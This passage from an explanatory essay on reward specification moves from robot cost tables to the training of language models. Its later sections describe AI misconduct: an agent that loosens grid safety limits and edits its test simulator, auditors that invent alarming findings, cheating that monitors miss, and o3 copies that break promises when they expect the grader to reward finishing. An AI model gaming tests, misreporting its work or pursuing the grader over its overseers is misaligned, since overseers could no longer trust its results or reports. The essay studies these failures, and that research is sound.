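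A designer can work in the same way, with her costs as the principles and her reactions to the robot's behaviour as the judgments. This differs from tuning by eye, which revises only the costs, and from trusting the first cost table completely, which revises only the behaviour. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against pushing the comparison with optimisation too far, because an optimiser looks for the best solution to a fixed objective, whereas reflective equilibrium can change the objective. The warning also applies to inverse reward design, which assumes that the designer's true reward already exists, whereas the designer in the ramp example had no view about shaken parcels until she saw the robot stop.

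If a designer revises the costs whenever she dislikes the result, the method only fits the answers she already prefers, and she may never learn anything from the costs. She should therefore sometimes accept a result she dislikes. For example, Elkan's bank refuses a $10,000 purchase that has a 97% chance of being genuine. Approving such purchases loses the bank an average of $106 each, while refusing them loses only $18.80. A manager might want to change the costs because the refusal looks like bad service, but unless the manager can find a mistake in the four costs, it is better to accept the refusals. At the nursery school, by contrast, the designer should keep her judgment that hitting five children is worse than hitting one, whatever the cost table implies.

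The source of the judgments also matters. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes two safeguards. The first is to set aside judgments that people make in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. A delivery company that pays for late parcels should distrust its own feeling that the robot is too careful. The second is to add background theories that rest on evidence largely independent of the judgments. For the robot, that evidence might include injury statistics and what people will pay to reduce a risk. Philosophers call reflective equilibrium "wide" when it includes such theories. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that they widened the method to answer the complaint that it is too conservative, an objection that Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, calls longstanding.

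These safeguards answer much of the charge, but stopping when the designer no longer feels inclined to change anything is still a weak rule. The designer who settled on 99 because the complaints had stopped also met it. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, remark that hardly anyone had tried to define the method formally, so a designer can't look up a test for whether she has finished. She can do what the Crusher team did, which was to keep some expert routes out of the learning and use them to check the result. If the costs she settled on for one set of cases also give answers she accepts in cases she set aside, she has done more than fit her preferences to the first set.

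### If the robot misunderstands its designer

The main objection to treating behaviour or tuned costs as evidence is that the inference depends on a model of the person who produced them. If that model is wrong, the robot can reach a false conclusion with high confidence, even from good evidence.

In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person in a grid can head for a small reward nearby or a larger one farther away. The person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the small reward, and goes there. A robot that assumes the person has seen both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to them as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming that the person was roughly rational harmed the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. A robot programmed to expect the right kind of mistake could often still infer the right reward.

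How accurate does the model have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. When actions can vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the robot to a badly wrong reward. The squared error can be more than half the largest possible. But the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe. Under a further condition, the error has a limit:

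$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model}$$

The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Roughly, the condition is that if an action becomes less attractive as the reward for something rises, further rises never make it more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break the condition, but in their experiments, including some with human players of Lunar Lander, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward. Improving the model therefore seems worthwhile even if it will never be perfect.

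The robot can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that researchers can treat many kinds of evidence, including written rewards, physical corrections and switching a robot off, as a person picking one option from a set. The robot assumes that the choice was roughly the best for the intended reward, but the set is often unstated. Suppose the designer tried collision costs of 999 and 99, and kept 99. She has shown only that 99 worked better than 999, so the true cost could be 300. But if the robot assumes she considered every number in between, it will conclude that the true cost is close to 99. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and updates strongly towards the opposite of what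 the person wants.

Inverse reward design further assumes that the designer's function works well where she designed it. The reward functions that Booth and colleagues collected, more than half of which failed in some layouts of a small grid, suggest that this is optimistic. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption. They keep the handwritten reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

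$$\hat r = r_{\text{written}} + g$$

In one method, a system trains on the current reward, and a person compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that copies human drivers. If the written reward is already higher for the run the person prefers, the method keeps its correction to the reward close to zero for both runs. If not, it mostly lowers the reward for the rejected run, because people more often write rewards that are too high for bad behaviour than too low for good behaviour.

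In simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic and watering tomatoes, using comparisons to repair the reward did at least as well as every alternative tested, usually with far fewer comparisons. All the comparisons were generated from the simulators' true rewards rather than by people, who might be less consistent. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the behaviour worse.

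More data won't help a robot if the true objective isn't among its candidates, because it can only choose the least bad of several wrong answers. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot estimate how well any of its candidates explains what the person did. It uses the same $\beta$ as in inverse reward design, but the robot infers $\beta$ instead of assuming a fixed value. If no candidate explains a person's push well, the inferred $\beta$ is low and the robot barely changes its costs.

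In one of their tests, a robot arm carried a cup at the wrong angle, and people pushed the arm to keep the cup upright. The robot had a cost for height above the table but none for the cup's angle. With a fixed $\beta$, it treated the pushes as information about height and began to move erratically. With an estimated $\beta$, it mostly left its costs unchanged. In a study with 12 people, estimating $\beta$ significantly reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant cost and made no significant difference when the robot had it. The robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright, because someone would have to add the missing cost first.

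The remedy fails when a wrong candidate happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot had no cost for that, but it did have one for closeness to a laptop on the table. From one starting position, some people's routes also stayed well away from the laptop. Given one of those routes, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence fell when it was given all twelve people's routes, because some passed close to the laptop. The researchers expect such mistakes to become more common as robots consider more candidates, since almost any single demonstration will then fit one of them.

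## Do learned systems pursue the objective they were given?

The braking robot looks up its costs every time it acts, but most learned systems don't. Training uses the costs to adjust a system's parameters, and afterwards the system acts without consulting them. The designer's intentions can get lost at three points:

- What she writes down may differ from what she wants.
- Training may reward something other than what she wrote, because her loss is hard to minimise or hard to measure.
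- A system that earned high rewards in training may do something unwanted in a new situation.

Careful specification gives the designer direct control over the written objective and a standard for checking what training rewards. It has much less influence over what the system does in situations that training never covered, because many different habits can earn the same rewards.

### A bonus for holding the parcel

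Written rewards often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it, as in the self-driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for a useful intermediate step can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Their model has three states, which fit the delivery robot well. The robot waits at the depot, where an order arrives with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It can then hold the parcel for any number of steps, at a cost of 1 per step. Delivering the parcel earns a large reward $M$ and sends the robot back to the depot.

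With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a robot that always delivers at once takes 102 steps per round on average, 100 of them at the depot, and earns 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer, hoping to speed up learning, replaces the cost of holding a parcel with a reward of 5, prompt delivery earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, while holding the same parcel forever earns 5 per step. The robot then never delivers anything, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

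A much smaller bonus would do the same damage. If holding a parcel earns $b$, the robot keeps it whenever

$$b > \frac{b+100}{102}$$

which is true for any $b$ above 0.99, less than 1% of the reward for a delivery.

To state the general result, Marklund and colleagues use the value of a state, $V_*(s)$, which measures how much an ideal agent gains in the long run from starting there. Holding a parcel has a low reward but a high value, because a delivery comes next. A written reward $\hat r$ confuses the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from its scale and zero point,

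$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

with $\beta$ above 0 and no more than 1. For any fixed $\beta$, however small, they prove that the robot will hold its parcel forever once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

The mistake is so harmful in this environment because the robot can't often reach the best state and can easily stay in one that is bad in itself but valuable for what it leads to. If an order were always waiting at the depot, the bonus would have to exceed 50 before the robot stopped delivering. Potential-based shaping also avoids the problem, because the robot would gain the bonus when it picked up the parcel, get nothing for continuing to hold it, and lose the bonus when it delivered it.

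Rewards that a program learns from people's choices can contain the same mistake. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and chose them for her health. A common way of learning rewards assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two short sequences of events they are shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider where each sequence leads, and each sequence is one step long, then with enough data the program learns the value and treats it as the reward.

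Similarly, in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder that the player has to use on the way to a key. The researchers imagine a more serious case, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is a step towards recovery, so a reward function learned from therapists' transcripts would probably give credit for it. But a cured patient stops coming, so the AI could get more reward by asking for one-minute exercises forever.

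The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect real rewards to fit their formula only loosely. But careful specification can correct the mistake. A designer who asks why holding a parcel matters, as Shi and Knox's procedure requires, will find that it matters only because of the delivery. A reward learned from choices is harder to correct, since nobody asked Alice why she chose the vegetables.

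### How much would the designer have to write?

Textbooks also recommend rewarding only outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that this becomes dangerous when the system is capable enough. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends on outcomes but not on the actions that led to them.

Researchers have imagined an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. This increases both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out both tricks once she knew about them, but the researchers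 argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Their formal argument compares two agents that don't know what people want. The first also knows nothing about its environment, so it is useless but usually harmless. They compare it to a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The second knows its environment perfectly and maximises an arbitrary objective. It is much worse, because it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set somewhere between the values of these two agents' results.

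The question is then how much a written reward $\hat r$ must reveal about the true reward $r^*$ for a fully informed agent to stay above the threshold. Measured in bits, the answer is at least

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \frac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

$\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best objective anyone could choose knowing nothing about people's wishes or the environment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$ measures how different two probabilities are. For the outcome that is easiest to bring about, $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could achieve it if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

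The bound is large when $p$ is small, because the designer must identify enough good outcomes for at least one of them to be possible. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the written reward then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. No hand-written cost table contains that much information, though a large language model does. The bound is meant for far larger cases, where each outcome takes terabytes to describe and there are perhaps billions of outcomes to describe.

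The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that her values are unrelated to what is possible. Most importantly, it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human preferences are much more regular than that. For example, a short phrase like "nobody gets hurt" covers countless outcomes.

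Marklund and colleagues respond by grouping outcomes of equal value. They argue that this helps little if outcomes in the same group tend to be possible in the same environments. That seems the weakest step, because some outcome in which nobody gets hurt is possible in almost every environment, even though each exact version is possible in very few.

The result is still a reason to be wary of writing the costs once and then leaving a very capable system to minimise them. The braking robot can only brake or drive on, so a missing cost can do only limited damage. A system with millions of possible actions is more likely to find one whose harm the designer forgot to include in the costs.

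A second theorem in the paper is more encouraging. However little a reward reveals about people's wishes, some such reward, combined with some limit on how hard the agent optimises it, will do better than an uninformed policy. Developers of language models already apply such limits when they keep a model close to its earlier version during training or stop training early. The theorem doesn't establish how tight the limit should be. The researchers also suggest correcting the reward continually while the agent works, which means giving up on a specification that is complete from the start.

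### When a convenient loss gives the right answer

Even if the designer has written exactly the loss she means, training may minimise a different one, called a surrogate loss, for the reasons Langford's readers gave. A spam filter, for example, usually minimises something like hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes. In 2006 the statisticians Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe worked out when minimising a surrogate gives the right answer.

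Let $y$ be 1 for spam and −1 for a genuine email. The filter gives each email a score $f$ and calls it spam if the score is positive. Most surrogate losses depend only on the product $z = yf$, which is positive when the filter is right. Hinge loss, for example, is $\phi(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$. Now take a group of emails that look exactly alike to the filter, 70% of them spam. The filter makes the fewest mistakes by calling them all spam. Its average surrogate loss is

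$$0.7\,\phi(f) + 0.3\,\phi(-f)$$

At a score of zero, the slope of this average is $(0.7 - 0.3)\,\phi'(0)$. If $\phi$ slopes downwards at zero, the filter can reduce its loss by raising the score. If $\phi$ is also convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the lowest average loss is at a positive score, so the filter calls the emails spam. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved that a convex surrogate gives the right answer for every such group exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there.

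Hinge loss, log loss and squared loss all meet this condition. The perceptron loss, $\max(0,-z)$, doesn't, because it has a corner at zero. For the emails above, its average is $0.3f$ when the score $f$ is positive and $0.7|f|$ when it is negative. The average is therefore lowest when the score is exactly zero, which leaves the emails unclassified.

The guarantee also assumes that the filter can give every group of emails whatever score suits it. Suppose instead that it multiplies the number of links in an email by a single weight $w$. Its training data consist of nine spam emails with one link each and a genuine newsletter with 20 links. With any positive weight, the filter gets only the newsletter wrong. With any negative weight, it gets the nine spam emails wrong. The total hinge loss is

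$$9\max(0,\,1-w) + \max(0,\,1+20w)$$

The total hinge loss is smallest at $w = -0.05$, where it equals 9.45. At $w = 1$ it is 21, and as a positive weight shrinks towards zero it approaches 10. Training therefore chooses a filter that misclassifies nine out of ten emails, although a filter of the same form could have classified nine correctly. Langford's bound still holds, but it allows an error rate of up to 94.5%, because the average hinge loss is 0.945 and an ideal filter's would be zero.

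A designer who has written down the loss she cares about can find this fault in a minute by counting the filter's mistakes. If she then lets the filter add a constant to its score, minimising the hinge loss produces a filter that classifies all ten emails correctly.

### Published principles and training rewards

No such theorem connects language models' written objectives with their training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe in ordinary prose how the companies want their models to behave. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own instructions above those of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions above users'. Anthropic's constitution generally puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness and gives reasons for its priorities. Both are specifications that people can dispute without having seen a model answer a question.

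Reinforcement learning requires a number for each attempt, so developers have to turn principles written in prose into scores. One way is to have another model judge answers against a written principle, as in constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. For programming tasks, the reward can be whether the code passes a set of tests. The tests don't measure whether the model was honest about how it passed them, so a model can get the full reward for work that violates the published principles.

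OpenAI has also tried rewarding the desired traits more directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, chosen to exercise traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The list of traits is a specification, but the researchers judged the training by its results on more than 50 benchmarks. Compared with a model given the same computing power but not this training, the new one did better on over 80% of them, including in fields the training hadn't covered.

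*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to train a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The first reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were. The second gave the auditor a pass or fail on models in which the researchers had planted a behaviour. Neither worked, because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

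They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and added models with nothing to find. The best auditor scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. The researchers had changed the reward because they disliked the behaviour, which is tuning. But adding models with nothing to find also corrected an omission in the task, and would be justified for any auditor. An auditor that only investigates models with something to find loses little by always reporting a problem.

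Some adjustments are harder to defend, such as subtracting a penalty from a model's reward when a monitor detects cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can reward cheating that the monitor misses. Training then penalises getting caught, when the developer meant to penalise the cheating itself. They instead send what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented even some kinds of cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, while the models still learned the task.

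### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the standard example, described by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a simple video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new level but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

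In training, running to the right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. The reward function already stated the objective correctly, so rewriting it couldn't have fixed the agent, and the designers had to change the levels instead.

Changing the cost from one per collision to one per person hit is enough to correct the braking robot's behaviour outside the nursery school, because the robot computes its actions from its costs. If it had instead learned to drive from rewards in the business park, where everyone walks alone, the two cost functions would have produced identical rewards throughout its training. The robot could not have learned the difference between them, even if the designer had written the right one.

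Researchers know a little about which of the possible goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. The features that stood out most strongly influenced how the agents' behaviour carried over. To predict what a robot will do, its designer therefore has to look at what stood out in its training as well as at its cost function.

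### Pleasing the grader

A language model that reasons about its own training could instead aim to do whatever the grader will reward. Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. It behaves exactly like a model that aims to do what the developer wants, as long as the grader rewards that behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too. They instilled the new belief by training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented it as fact. Putting the belief in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a capable model may recognise a test.

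Their first attempts failed. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a particular coding style. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law and adopted the style. A change in behaviour could therefore mean that the model had guessed what its developer wanted.

The researchers solved this by making the authorities disagree. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards some feature $f$ and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often the feature appears in a copy's work, the measure is

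$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A model that ignores both authorities scores 0, and one that always follows the grader scores 1. Most of the tests used features that were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in code.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. They also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original model. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the gap grew far less in a second model, Kimi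 K2.5, which had also learned the cheating less strongly.

The main subject was OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering. The researchers compared copies from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend varied from test to test. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

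In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. Half the copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
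|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

With further training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward. Earlier in training, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under one belief about the grader as under the other. Late in training, they were about 68 times as high. When the copies had learned that the grader rewards honesty, the late one was more honest than the earlier one.

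These results warrant caution. The invented documents probably drew attention to honesty in general, since they reduced promise-breaking in the early copy whichever belief they taught. Differences between the two sets of documents might also have favoured one authority. Unlike the version of o3 that OpenAI released, these copies had no safety training.

Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. However, this was one person's course project on one model.

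Other models do show signs of reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the model wrote nothing about grading. A model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness, but Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

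### Why varied training might make it worse

Why would training make a model more attentive to its grader? In the simplest account, a habit spreads if attempts that involve it earn more than those that don't. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts a model works out what the grader checks, and that these attempts earn 0.9 on average while the rest earn 0.5. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share rises to

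$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

after one round, and to about 68% after five. Nobody has to intend this, and nothing in the written reward need mention graders.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to replace such informal stories with measurement. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper checks the framework on a range of training set-ups and models.

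The variety of training tasks could also matter. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can earn extra reward 1,000 times. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn it only ten times. In both cases, working out what the grader checks can earn extra reward in all 1,000 rounds.

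*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety in training allows it to dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in how common the reasoning is at first multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. The author offers this as a hypothesis about real training, not a measurement of it.

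The usual fix for the agent that runs past the coin is to train it on more varied levels, so that it earns reward only by seeking the coin. If the hypothesis is right, more variety won't remove reward-seeking and may even make it more common, because a reward-seeker does well on every level where the grader is accurate.

### Can developers avoid adjusting by results?

Developers have good reasons to keep changing their training in response to what a model does. They can find out whether an agent has learned to seek coins or to run to the right by moving the coin, but not by reading the reward function. Rosu and Wang had a clear idea of what a good audit was, but they still had to see an auditor invent evidence before they knew what was wrong with their rewards. Marklund and colleagues' work on fixed objectives also supports continual correction, because the designer then doesn't have to anticipate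 every outcome. When behaviour is learned, a developer who refused to look at results would be relying on a connection between the reward and the behaviour that nobody can guarantee.

These adjustments can weaken the connection further. Suppose a developer catches a model breaking promises and trains it to stop. An honest model would learn to give promises more weight, whereas a reward-seeker might learn only that the grader penalises broken promises in tests like this one. Both would then pass the test. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against bad behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. That evidence is preliminary, but it fits the results for o3.

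The same doubt applies to good results. On Jagadeesh and colleagues' benchmarks, training on beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the situations used in training, and the improvements persisted when people tried to undermine them. This is evidence against the idea that models learn only narrow habits. But a model that had learned to recognise what graders of such traits look for would also improve on most of the benchmarks.

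A developer can therefore keep adjusting the training while knowing less and less about why the model behaves well. Better wording in the Model Spec or the constitution wouldn't solve this. Even if the late copy of o3 had been given either document as its official objective, someone predicting whether it would keep a promise would still have needed to know what it believed about its grader.
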